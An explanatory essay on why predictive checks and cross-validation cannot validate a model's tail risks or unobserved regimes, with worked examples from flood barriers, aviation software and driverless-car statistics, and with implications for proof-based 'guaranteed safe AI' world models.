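# Why checks against data cannot validate a model's tail events and unobserved regimes

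## What a safety proof asks of a world model

Model validation means comparing a mathematical model with recorded data before relying on the model. Engineers, insurers, weather forecasters and epidemiologists do it, and most of their methods belong to two families. A predictive check compares the recorded data with data simulated from the fitted model. Cross-validation fits the model to part of the data and scores its predictions on the rest.

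Poor results in checks against data are a good reason to distrust a model. Good results are harder to interpret, because the checks cover only recorded events, and important decisions often depend on events that nobody has recorded, such as a flood larger than any in the archive or a reactor fault that has never occurred. A model can closely match decades of data and still be badly wrong about such events. Statisticians and engineers have long known this, and it is now also a problem for AI safety, where several research groups hope to prove mathematically that an AI system will not cause harm. Such a proof needs a model of the system's surroundings, and its conclusion holds within that model.

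### A barrier and its record

In an invented example, engineers have measured the highest load on a flood barrier in each of the last 50 years, and none of these loads exceeded the barrier's strength. They want to know the probability of an overload next year.

We write x for the unknown yearly probability of an overload. A generative model is a recipe for producing data like those on record. Here the recipe is to pick a value of x and then, for each year, toss a coin that lands on "overload" with probability x. Formally, the model is a joint probability distribution over the yearly results, which the engineers can observe, and x, which they cannot. The textbook *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) uses "model" in this sense and works through the same calculation for a coin of unknown bias.

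The joint distribution is the product of a prior and a likelihood. The prior is the distribution over x before anyone looks at the record. The likelihood is the probability of the record for a given x, which for 50 clear years is (1 − x)^50. If x were 10%, 50 clear years would occur only about once in 200 tries, so the record is strong evidence against that value. The probability would be 95% if x were 0.1% and 99.5% if x were 0.01%, so the record barely distinguishes those two values, although one is ten times the other.

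Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. This gives the posterior, the distribution over x given the record. Averaging the model's forecasts over the posterior gives the predictive distribution, which here is a single number, the chance of an overload next year. If an engineer starts by treating every value of x between 0 and 1 as equally likely, fifty years without an overload lower the estimate from 1 in 2 to 1 in 52. If a colleague starts from a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 999, the same record lowers the estimate only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,050. Their final estimates differ because their priors do. A fuller model would draw the load itself, in tonnes, and its estimate would depend on the shape the engineers chose for the high end of the load distribution, as the estimate here depends on the prior.

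A probabilistic program is a model of this kind written as computer code. It is an ordinary program that can also draw values at random and condition on observed values. A program for the barrier would take a few lines. The same notation can also express simulators of traffic or particle collisions, which makes it a popular candidate for modelling an AI system's surroundings.

Writing down the whole recipe can also show the limits of what we can learn from the observations, as Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bayesian workflow*, a guide to applied statistics. For example, measurements taken far apart in time may not distinguish a process with a complicated memory from one whose errors are nearly independent. The barrier recipe makes this kind of assumption by treating the years as independent. The engineers supplied that assumption themselves, as well as the assumption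 that x is constant.

### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave several earlier research programmes a common name, guaranteed safe AI, and a common structure with three parts. The world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states formally which outcomes are acceptable, often as a limit on the probability of harm. The verifier is a procedure that proves whether the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

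A safety proof needs a world model because harm depends on outcomes. Without one, a verifier can prove only facts about a system's inputs and outputs, such as that a controller never issues a certain command. It can't prove whether that command would flood a town, because that depends on the river. One of the paper's examples is a screening system for DNA synthesis, which should reject any sequence that could help to make a pathogen. Its world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease, so a proof about the screener can be only as good as the biology in that model.

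The paper's appendix defines a world model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes. A specification is a function that takes a policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range. None of these functions takes the real world as an input, so the real world affects the result only through the people or algorithms that chose the model.

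Suppose an AI controller runs the gates of the flood barrier, under a specification that caps the yearly probability of an overload at 1 in 500, and the two models above are rival descriptions of the barrier under that controller. The verifier correctly calculates a probability of 1 in 1,050 from the colleague's model, so the controller passes, and 1 in 52 from the engineer's model, so it fails.

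Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because they think testing cannot give enough assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also argue that any empirical evaluation assumes that the inputs in testing resemble the inputs in use. A model-based proof is supposed to avoid that assumption by covering situations that no tester tried. It does so only if the model is right about those situations, and if the only evidence for the model is its fit to recorded data, relying on it there requires a similar assumption, that the recorded data resemble the situations in use. The definition of guaranteed safe AI addresses this worry by saying that the world model should cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too many effects, but no test on existing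 data can show that a model does this.

### How far the conclusion reaches

Computer scientists had this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) distinguished a program's relationship to a model from the model's relationship to the world. Program verification deals with the first, but Smith wrote that there was no theory at all for the second. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson likewise wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

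How much this matters for a very small probability is a question with a numerical answer. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of the catastrophe X on condition that the report's argument A is sound. The probability that a decision-maker needs is

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

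Suppose the safety argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that it has a serious flaw, and a flaw would raise the risk to one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the case in which the argument is flawed. The one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is an assumption, though Ord and colleagues think it generous. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny of the leading ones. Retractions in medicine are a crude guide to flaws in a formal model, but the conclusion holds even if the figure is far off, as long as the risk from a flawed argument is much larger than the reported risk.

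One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the risk estimate as easily as raise it. That is true of a claimed risk of 10%, but a claimed risk of one in a billion can hardly go lower. Another objection is that no argument is ever free of doubt, so the exercise is hopeless. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all the arguments have failed at once, and that the remaining chance may become small enough to accept.

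"Probing the Improbable" says an argument is sound if the background theory is adequate, the model drawn from it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. Calculation errors are common (hospital studies find wrong doses in roughly 1–2% of drug administrations), and a machine-checked proof nearly eliminates them, but it doesn't show that the theory or the model is adequate.

The imbalance grows as proofs become easier to produce. The British research agency ARIA funds a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports moving £18 million from training specialised AI models to general tools for modelling and verification, partly because frontier AI had advanced faster than the programme expected. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. World models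 have not become similarly easy to build. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists models with formal guarantees as a research goal and calls them "challenging to construct". A more recent proposal, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), would have agents learn such models as they act, with a measurable error. That would be progress, but an error measured through experience covers only the situations the agent has met.

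Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They seem right to say that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so a regulator can dispute them. They also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI system can reliably carry out elaborate and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. A planner needs accuracy along the path of its plan, whereas a safety proof needs it for every harmful outcome under the specification, including accidents that are not part of any plan.

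### Three gaps in a record

Recorded data can fail to inform a model in three ways, and a road junction has examples of all three. Smith describes traffic lights that sense vehicles with metal detectors under the road and whose timing depends on a model of how long vehicles take to cross.

A model's tail is the set of extreme outcomes to which it assigns very low probability. Smith once saw a tractor still halfway across an intersection when the lights turned green for the cross traffic. The designers had modelled crossing time, and the tractor's time was at the far end of the distribution. A short log of crossings might not include a tractor, but a long enough log would, although collecting it may take too long to be practical.

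Collecting more data under the same conditions does not help validate a model for conditions absent from the data. A regime is a set of conditions under which one stable pattern of cause and effect holds, and an unobserved regime is one from which the data contain no cases. Someone who has driven only on dry summer roads learns nothing about braking on ice from another summer of driving. Dalrymple and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which a driverless car covers a million miles without needing its test driver to intervene. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, provided that its surroundings stay the same. But people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them, and the million miles would then come from a regime that has ended. Gelman and colleagues mention a common statistical version, in which a linear model fits well at first and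 fails when data arrive from new conditions.

Some causes are also missing from every candidate model. Bicycles often contain too little metal to trigger the detectors, so a cyclist can wait at a red light indefinitely. A log compiled from the detectors would show no cyclists, however many were waiting. Bayes' rule can't correct the omission because it only shifts probability among the candidate models, which cover metal and crossing times but not bicycles.

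A world model can leave out a common cause. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, which the designers of the newly installed system had not considered. Officials doubted the alarm, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and launched no weapons. As Smith argues, a proof that the software was correct would not have prevented the false alarm, because the model left out the moon. A later article, *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, argues more generally that reliable automated judgement depends on describing all the relevant circumstances in advance.

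The boundaries between these gaps depend on how the modeller sets up the model. A tractor is a tail event if all crossing times come from one distribution, but part of an unobserved regime if harvest season has its own pattern and the log covers only the winter. In either case, the practical question is whether more data of the same kind would ever reveal the error.

### The claim

Passing a check against recorded data is evidence that a model is accurate for the outcomes, conditions and causes with enough recorded cases to have exposed a serious error. Claims about other outcomes, conditions or causes rest on assumptions that the check did not test.

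Data from ordinary years carry information about extreme ones only through an assumption about the shape of the load distribution. If the engineers knew that shape exactly and needed only its scale, they could determine the probability of enormous loads from data on moderate ones. But a check on moderate loads tests the assumed shape only in the range where those loads fell.

Extrapolation can still be justified. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. That theory supports predictions about loads that a particular bridge has never carried, and it has its own evidence, much of it from experiments on materials and structures elsewhere. The colleague's figure of 1 in 1,050 for the barrier may also be correct, but its support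 would have to come from whatever justified the prior, perhaps the hydrology of the river and strength tests on the steel. An auditor deciding whether to trust the proof should ask to see that evidence, because the 50 clear years would have looked much the same if the true risk were ten times higher.

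## How predictive checks and cross-validation can pass two models that disagree about catastrophe

### Simulating the record again

A posterior predictive check tests a fitted model by comparing data simulated from it with the real record. The engineers with the flood barrier would draw a value of x, the yearly probability of an overload, from the posterior, use it to simulate 50 years, and compute a statistic such as the number of overloads. They would repeat this a few thousand times and compare the simulated numbers with the zero overloads in the real record.

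In the engineer's model, which started with every value of x equally likely, about half of the simulated records (51/101) have no overload. In the colleague's model, which started from the beta distribution, about 95% have none. Zero overloads is an ordinary result under either model, so both pass. But next year's risk is 1 in 52 under the engineer's model, which is above the 1-in-500 limit, and 1 in 1,050 under the colleague's, which is below it.

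In general notation, y is the recorded data, θ stands for the model's unknown parameters, ỹ is a simulated dataset and T is the statistic. The simulated datasets come from the posterior predictive distribution

p(ỹ | y) = ∫ p(ỹ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ,

and analysts often summarise the comparison with a p-value,

p = P(T(ỹ) ≥ T(y) | y),

which is the share of simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. A value close to 0 or 1 indicates a misfit. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) lists three ingredients of any such check: a distribution that generates synthetic data, a diagnostic function (here T) and a real dataset. Apart from their part in fitting the model, the real data enter only through T(y), which is usually a single number.

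### Leaving out one observation at a time

Leave-one-out cross-validation uses more of the data. The analyst removes one observation, fits the model to the rest, and notes the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the missing value. This is the log score for that observation. Repeating the procedure for all n observations and adding up the scores gives

elpd_LOO = Σ log p(y_i | y_−i),

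where y_−i is the dataset without observation i, and "elpd" stands for expected log predictive density. A higher total is better. For continuous data, a probability density takes the place of the probability.

For the barrier, each left-out year is predicted from 49 clear ones. The engineer's model gives a clear year a probability of 50/51, and the colleague's gives it 1,048/1,049. The log probabilities over 50 years total −0.99 and −0.05, so the colleague has a small lead of 0.94 nats, the unit of natural logarithms. Vehtari and Bockting (2025), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, describe software that flags any gap below 4, and any dataset with fewer than 100 observations, because its error estimates are unreliable there. When two models make such similar predictions, they write, "we can use either model for prediction". That advice is sensible for forecasting ordinary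 years, but it can't settle an argument about a 1-in-500 limit.

The leave-one-out score depends on the probability a model gives to each recorded value. Since probabilities add up to one, giving more to recorded values leaves less for everything else, but it doesn't determine how the model divides the rest among outcomes nobody has recorded.

### Two tails

The barrier models make slightly different predictions even for ordinary years, so a longer record would gradually separate them. Two models can also agree exactly about everything short of an extreme.

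Suppose that two models, with no parameters left to fit, give the same distribution for a load up to some threshold and the same probability, 0.001 per trial, of exceeding it. They differ only in the distribution of the excess, the amount by which a load passes the threshold. In the lighter-tailed model, the excess follows an exponential distribution with scale 1, so the probability that it is greater than z is e^(−z). In the heavier-tailed model, it follows a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard choice for values beyond a threshold, with shape 0.5 and scale 1, so that probability is (1 + z/2)^(−2).

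| Distance past the threshold | Lighter tail, expected cases per million trials | Heavier tail, expected cases per million trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 368 | 444 |
| 3 | 50 | 160 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 28 |

If a load ten units past the threshold would destroy the barrier, the probability of destruction per trial is about 4.5 in 100 million under the first model and 2.8 in 100,000 under the second, or about 600 times as high.

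Suppose the engineers have data from 1,000 trials. The chance that none of them exceeded the threshold is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none did, every recorded value lies where the two models are identical, so their log scores are equal. Their cross-validation scores are equal too, because neither model has anything to refit when observations are left out. A predictive check on the largest recorded load, m, has a p-value of 1 − F(m)^1000, where F(m) is the probability that a single load stays below m. This p-value is the same for both models because they share the same F up to the threshold. Since F(m) is at most 0.999, the p-value is at least 0.63, and both models pass easily.

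Bayes' rule doesn't help to choose between them either. For two models A and B,

P(A | y) / P(B | y) = [p(y | A) / p(y | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The ratio in the first bracket is the Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model predicted the data than the other. Here it is exactly 1, so the 1,000 trials leave the odds between the models unchanged. An engineer who began with even odds still calculates an average risk of 1.4 in 100,000, while one who began by giving the heavier tail a 1% chance still calculates about 3 in 10 million.

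The same holds if the shape of the tail is an unknown parameter instead of a fixed number. If its prior is independent of the other parameters and no recorded value passes the threshold, the posterior for the shape is identical to the prior. The argument also applies when the outcomes aren't extreme. Two models that differ only in their predictions for an unobserved regime, such as icy roads, also keep their prior odds.

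Two models fitted to real data can score almost equally in cross-validation and still have different tails. In *Roaches cross-validation model checking and comparison*, Vehtari (2017, updated 2026) compares two models of the number of cockroaches caught in 262 apartments during a pest control trial. The first is a negative binomial model, and the second is a Poisson model, the simplest standard model for counts, with an extra random level for each apartment. Cross-validation puts the second ahead by 1.4 nats with a standard error of 6.8, and Vehtari concludes that we can't know which predicts better. The negative binomial is equivalent to a Poisson model in which the apartments' levels follow a gamma distribution, whereas the second model makes them lognormal, which gives it a heavier tail. The ratio between the probabilities that the two models give to very large infestations therefore grows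 without limit as the infestations get larger. This hardly matters for the trial, which was meant to test whether the treatment worked.

### When the data would separate them

Loads past the threshold would eventually separate the two tails. The density of an excess z is e^(−z) in the lighter-tailed model and (1 + z/2)^(−3) in the heavier-tailed one, so each exceedance changes the log odds in favour of the heavier tail by

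z − 3 ln(1 + z/2).

If the heavier tail is true, z averages 2 and ln(1 + z/2) averages 0.5, so the average gain is 2 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5 nats per exceedance. This is the KL divergence between the two tails, the average loss in log score from forecasting with the lighter tail when the heavier is true. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes ln 20, or about 3 nats, which requires about six exceedances and therefore some 6,000 trials.

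The expression is negative for any excess between 0 and about 2.3, so an exceedance in that range is weak evidence for the lighter tail. Even when the heavier tail is true, 78% of exceedances fall in that range. The average gain comes from a few large values. An excess of 10 multiplies the odds for the heavier tail by about 100, while an excess of 1 divides them by 1.24. Most records with six exceedances would therefore leave the odds for the heavier tail below 20 to 1, and in nearly a quarter of them all six exceedances would wrongly favour the lighter tail.

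It takes longer still to establish that the tail is light. If the lighter tail is correct, each exceedance adds only 0.084 nats of evidence on average, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favour takes about 36 exceedances, or 36,000 trials. A safety case would usually need evidence for the lighter tail.

Cross-validation can clearly separate models with different tails once the data include extreme values. Vehtari and Bockting analyse reaction times from 18 people whose sleep was restricted to three hours a night. In cross-validation, a model with normally distributed errors scores 41 nats worse (standard error 13) than the same model with Student's t errors, which have heavier tails. The difference is large because the data contain a few outliers to which the normal model assigns almost no probability.

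### The choice of statistic

A predictive check can reveal a misfit only if the misfit affects the statistic being checked. In *Graphical posterior predictive checks using the bayesplot package*, Gabry (2026) models the number of cockroaches trapped in apartments, simulating 500 datasets from a Poisson model and 500 from a negative binomial model. In the real data, about 36% of the apartments had a count of zero. Almost none of the Poisson datasets contain any zeros, while the negative binomial datasets contain roughly the right share. But when Gabry checks the largest count instead, the Poisson model looks more realistic, because the negative binomial model sometimes produces enormous counts. Someone who ran only one of these checks could prefer either model, depending on which check they ran.

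The maximum is an obvious statistic to check when extremes matter, and *Edward* (2016), a paper on a library for probabilistic programming, uses it as the standard example. If one of the 1,000 loads had gone ten units past the threshold, the p-value for the maximum would be about 0.00005 under the lighter tail and 0.03 under the heavier one. The engineers would then have to discard the lighter-tailed model, but that load would already have destroyed the barrier. Before such a load occurs, passing the check shows only that a model can produce extremes as large as those on record, not that it gives the right probability to larger ones.

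Plots of simulated maxima can also mislead in the other direction, by making an engineer reject the heavier tail because its simulations look absurd next to the real record. Out of 500 simulated records of 1,000 trials each, the heavier-tailed model will produce about 14 with a load more than ten units past the threshold, and the lighter-tailed model will almost certainly produce none. But the recorded maximum is equally typical of both models, so the data don't support rejecting the heavier tail. The engineer might still be right to reject it, for example if the river can't physically carry that much water, but that evidence would come from hydrology.

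Some general-purpose tests are especially poor at detecting misfit in the tails. One common check computes, for each left-out observation, the probability the model gave to a value at or below it. If the model is well calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and that of an even spread. In simulations that fitted normal models to data from other distributions, *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) found this test poorly suited to detecting misfit in the tails. Newer tests in the same paper did much better on heavy-tailed data, but tails lighter than the normal model's were still hard to detect.

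In the two-tail example, the cumulative probabilities of the two models never differ by more than about 0.00012. The usual 5% cut-off for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is about 1.36 divided by the square root of the number of observations, so the cut-off doesn't shrink to that gap until there are more than 100 million trials. Comparing the likelihoods can tell the models apart with thousands of trials, but only because the engineers already have the right alternative in mind.

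### Using the data twice

Posterior predictive checks have a separate weakness because the analyst fits and tests the model on the same data. Fitting moves the model towards the data, so the simulated datasets resemble the real one more than they should. *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024) calls the procedure a self-consistency check and notes that its p-values cluster around 0.5. Posterior predictive checking is still the most widely used way to assess a Bayesian model, according to *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025).

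*Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) gives an extreme example, in which an analyst fits a normal distribution with an unknown mean and then checks the model using the sample mean. The fit has already placed the centre of the distribution at or very near the sample mean, so the p-value is 0.5 for any data, even data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017) advise choosing statistics unrelated to the fitted parameters, which would rule out this check.

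Very flexible models can also make predictive checks misleading. The cockroach model with a separate level for each apartment simulates data whose match with the real data "looks perfect", according to Vehtari, who attributes this partly to the model having one parameter per observation. Cross-validation is supposed to correct for such flexibility, but approximations to it can fail. Refitting a model once per observation is slow, so analysts usually approximate the leave-one-out scores by reweighting a single fit, a method from *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015). In the cockroach study, this approximation put the flexible model 275 nats ahead of the negative binomial, with a standard error of 18.5. The software warned that the result was unreliable, and when Vehtari refitted the model ten times, leaving out a tenth of the data each time,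 the lead shrank to the 1.4 nats reported above.

Testing on held-out data avoids using the same data to fit and check a model. In *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, Li and Huggins (2022) fit the model to one part of the data and check it on the rest. They prove that with enough data, a correct model fails a 5% check about 5% of the time, which isn't generally true of posterior predictive checks. A wrong model may still pass. For example, if a normal model assumes too large a variance and the statistic is the mean, the model will almost never fail the check, however large the error. Li and Huggins therefore propose a second version that divides the data into several parts and combines the results, and they prove that its chance of detecting a wrong model approaches one as the dataset grows.

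None of this helps with the two tails. Both models were fixed in advance, so there was no double use of the data to remove. The engineers' record contains no exceedances, so any part they hold out contains none either. Analysts can set a harder test by leaving out whole groups or periods instead of single observations, but they can only leave out periods for which they have data.

### Passing as a criterion

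Recent guides put much more weight on failing a check than on passing one. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, a review for physicists, conclude that passing posterior predictive checks is not sufficient to validate a model, and that almost all practical diagnostics are necessary but not sufficient. They note that a method that ignores the data and always returns the prior would perfectly pass a common test of calibration. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, gives a similar example of an estimated posterior that has collapsed onto the single best-fitting value and lost all its uncertainty, but might still pass a predictive check perfectly. Both works still recommend predictive checks, which Dax and colleagues count among the few diagnostics that can detect a simulator that doesn't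 match reality.

Passing these checks may be enough for other purposes. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025), a study of how people judge similarity, treats a predictive check as an assessment of a model's usefulness rather than its correctness. But a model that is useful for most questions can still be wrong about one that a safety proof might depend on.

This distinction is easier to miss when software runs the checks. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) turns checks from the statistical literature into automatic pass/fail tests for probabilistic programs. One of them passes a model of counts if the number of zeros in the data falls within the range the model predicts. Tests like this are an easy way to catch coding errors and poor fits, and developers of world models would benefit from running them. An auditor who sees a list of passes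 should still ask which tests would have failed if the tail had been wrong.

Some newer methods don't need a hand-picked statistic. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) fit a model in two ways. The first uses Bayes' rule. The second looks for the mixture of parameter values that best predicts the data, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. If the two fits disagree, the model family probably doesn't contain the process that produced the data. In a seismic imaging case study, the comparison revealed that the model had the sensors in the wrong places. But both fits depend on the data only through the probabilities that the model gives to recorded values. If the data contain no exceedances, a separate parameter for the shape of the tail would stay at its prior in both fits, so they would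 agree about it.

### Severe tests

"Bayesian workflow," by Gelman and colleagues, does not claim that its checks certify a model. It says there is no general way to choose which checks to run or to decide when a failed check calls for a change to the model. It regards a few direct checks as a good safeguard against gross errors. Beyond that, it recommends what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a model will probably fail if it is wrong about whatever the analyst most needs to know. CDC's *model adequacy*, a software guide from the US public health agency, similarly warns that most of its example checks cover things the model should handle easily, and that more useful tests would cover things it might not.

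Which misfits matter depends on the decision the model informs. Gelman and colleagues describe a survey in Bangladesh that asked households with arsenic in their wells whether they would switch to a neighbour's well. Cross-validation favoured one model over another by 16.4 nats, with a standard error of 4.4, and the misfit came from 10 to 15 households that had very high arsenic levels and did not switch. The analysts did not correct the remaining misfit, because models that fitted better led to the same recommendations. If the decision had been a safety limit that depended on the most contaminated wells, those households would have been the most important data.

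With 1,000 trials, no statistic can give the engineers a severe test for the barrier, meaning one that the lighter-tailed model is likely to fail if the heavier tail is true. A pair of records, one from each model, can be generated so that they differ in any single trial with probability only 0.00012, the largest gap between the models' cumulative probabilities. All 1,000 trials then match about 89% of the time. Any check must give the same result for identical records, so the lighter-tailed model can fail at most 11 percentage points more often when it is wrong than when it is right. If the engineers accept a 5% false alarm rate, their best possible check would catch the error at most 16% of the time.

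## How much data a claim about rare events needs

### The rule of three

If 1,000 trials are too few to settle the risk to the flood barrier, the engineers will want to know how many would be enough. Suppose that a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A clean record becomes good evidence against a given p once it is long enough to be surprising, which by convention means a chance of 5%:

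(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. Equivalently, n trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

For the barrier, 50 years without an overload support an upper limit of about 6% a year. Supporting the specification's limit of 1 in 500 would take about 1,500 years without an overload, or about 2,400 years with one. A confidence level of 95% means that a barrier worse than the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular barrier meets the limit also depends on a prior.

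The rule also does not use information about how close each load came to the barrier's strength. Extreme value theory does, but it requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some industries require failure rates far below those in the barrier example. The most quoted requirement is probably the one for civil airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). By the rule of three, testing that claim would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

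The requirement is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The fleet would fly about 100 million hours in that time, a thirtieth of what the test needs, so even if it had no such failures before retirement, that would not be enough to show that it met the requirement.

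Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a rare failure, but not enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester with a single copy would wait over a million years on average for the first failure, and using 10,000 copies would cut the wait to 114 years. They calculate that the wait would fall to about 16 months for a system that receives only one input a day, if a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second. But flight-control software handles ten or more inputs every second, so testers can't speed it up in this way.

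Another idea is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. This works for modest targets. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command-and-control system, the total running time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend lines of six experimental programs to the ultra-reliable range and found that, even if the trend held, the last bug that had to be found to reach that range would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

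The certification standard for aviation software gave no numerical failure rate because its drafters found no method that could provide enough confidence in one. It called for good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that this leaves a gap in the risk analysis. If the aircraft's safety depends on a one-in-a-billion figure that covers every kind of failure, good development practice doesn't show that the software meets that figure.

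### Test miles

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries and crashes are more frequent, so the same test requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash.

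The 275 million miles are a minimum. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have only about a 9% chance of driving that far without a death, so most such fleets would fail the test. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the cars would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a 20% improvement. They conclude that developers cannot demonstrate safety through test driving alone.

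There is now enough data to compare how often driverless cars and human drivers have common crashes. Waymo has one of the longest driverless records, with 271 million miles by the end of June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Both results are statistically significant. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

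When Waymo breaks its results down by city, each result rests on less data. Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and the company lists each as a 100% reduction. But the rule of three gives a different upper bound on the crash rate for each city.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Human rate of serious crashes per million miles | Upper limit for Waymo per million miles |
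|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The limit is less than a third of the human rate in Los Angeles but above it in Atlanta, where average human drivers covering the same distance would have had about a 15% chance of a clean record too.

Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result about them. It includes them in the figures for serious injuries. In an earlier post, Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter and probably passed 275 million in July. Those 275 million miles support Kalra and Paddock's claim only if nobody died in a crash involving the cars, whoever was at fault. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. The national death rate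 is also an imperfect benchmark, because it includes freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison. At the mid-2026 pace, driving the 11 billion miles needed to show a 20% improvement would take more than 50 years, although a much larger improvement could be shown much sooner.

All these calculations treat the failure rate as constant, but Waymo updates its software. The company pools the miles from all its releases because dividing them would leave too few for each. A claim about the current release therefore needs either enough miles driven with that release or an assumption about how its failure rate compares with that of earlier releases.

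### What the prior contributes when nothing has failed

As in the barrier example, the estimate from a clean record depends heavily on the prior. If the prior for p is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, then n clean trials turn it into a beta distribution with parameters a and b + n, whose mean is

a / (a + b + n).

Suppose two analysts see the same 1,000 clean trials. One starts from Beta(1,1), the flat prior of the first barrier model, and ends with a posterior mean of 1/1,002, or about 1 in 1,000. The other starts from Beta(0.01,1) and ends with a posterior mean of 0.01/1,001.01, or about 1 in 100,000.

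With the Beta(0.01,1) prior, the second analyst was nearly certain before the first trial that the system was extremely reliable. Under this prior, the probability that p is below x is x^0.01, so there is an 87% chance that p is below one in a million. The prior can still look modest, because its mean is about 1 in 100 and small parameters usually indicate weak beliefs. The record is about 900 times as probable under this prior as under Beta(1,1), but it would have been just as probable under many other priors concentrated near zero. Like the barrier's 50 clear years, 1,000 clean trials can hardly distinguish one very small failure probability from another.

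The flat prior is not especially neutral either. It gives nearly the same 95% limit as the rule of three, and a pessimistic forecast. Littlewood and Strigini show that with a flat prior on the failure rate per hour, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The median remaining time to failure reaches a billion hours only after a billion hours without failure.

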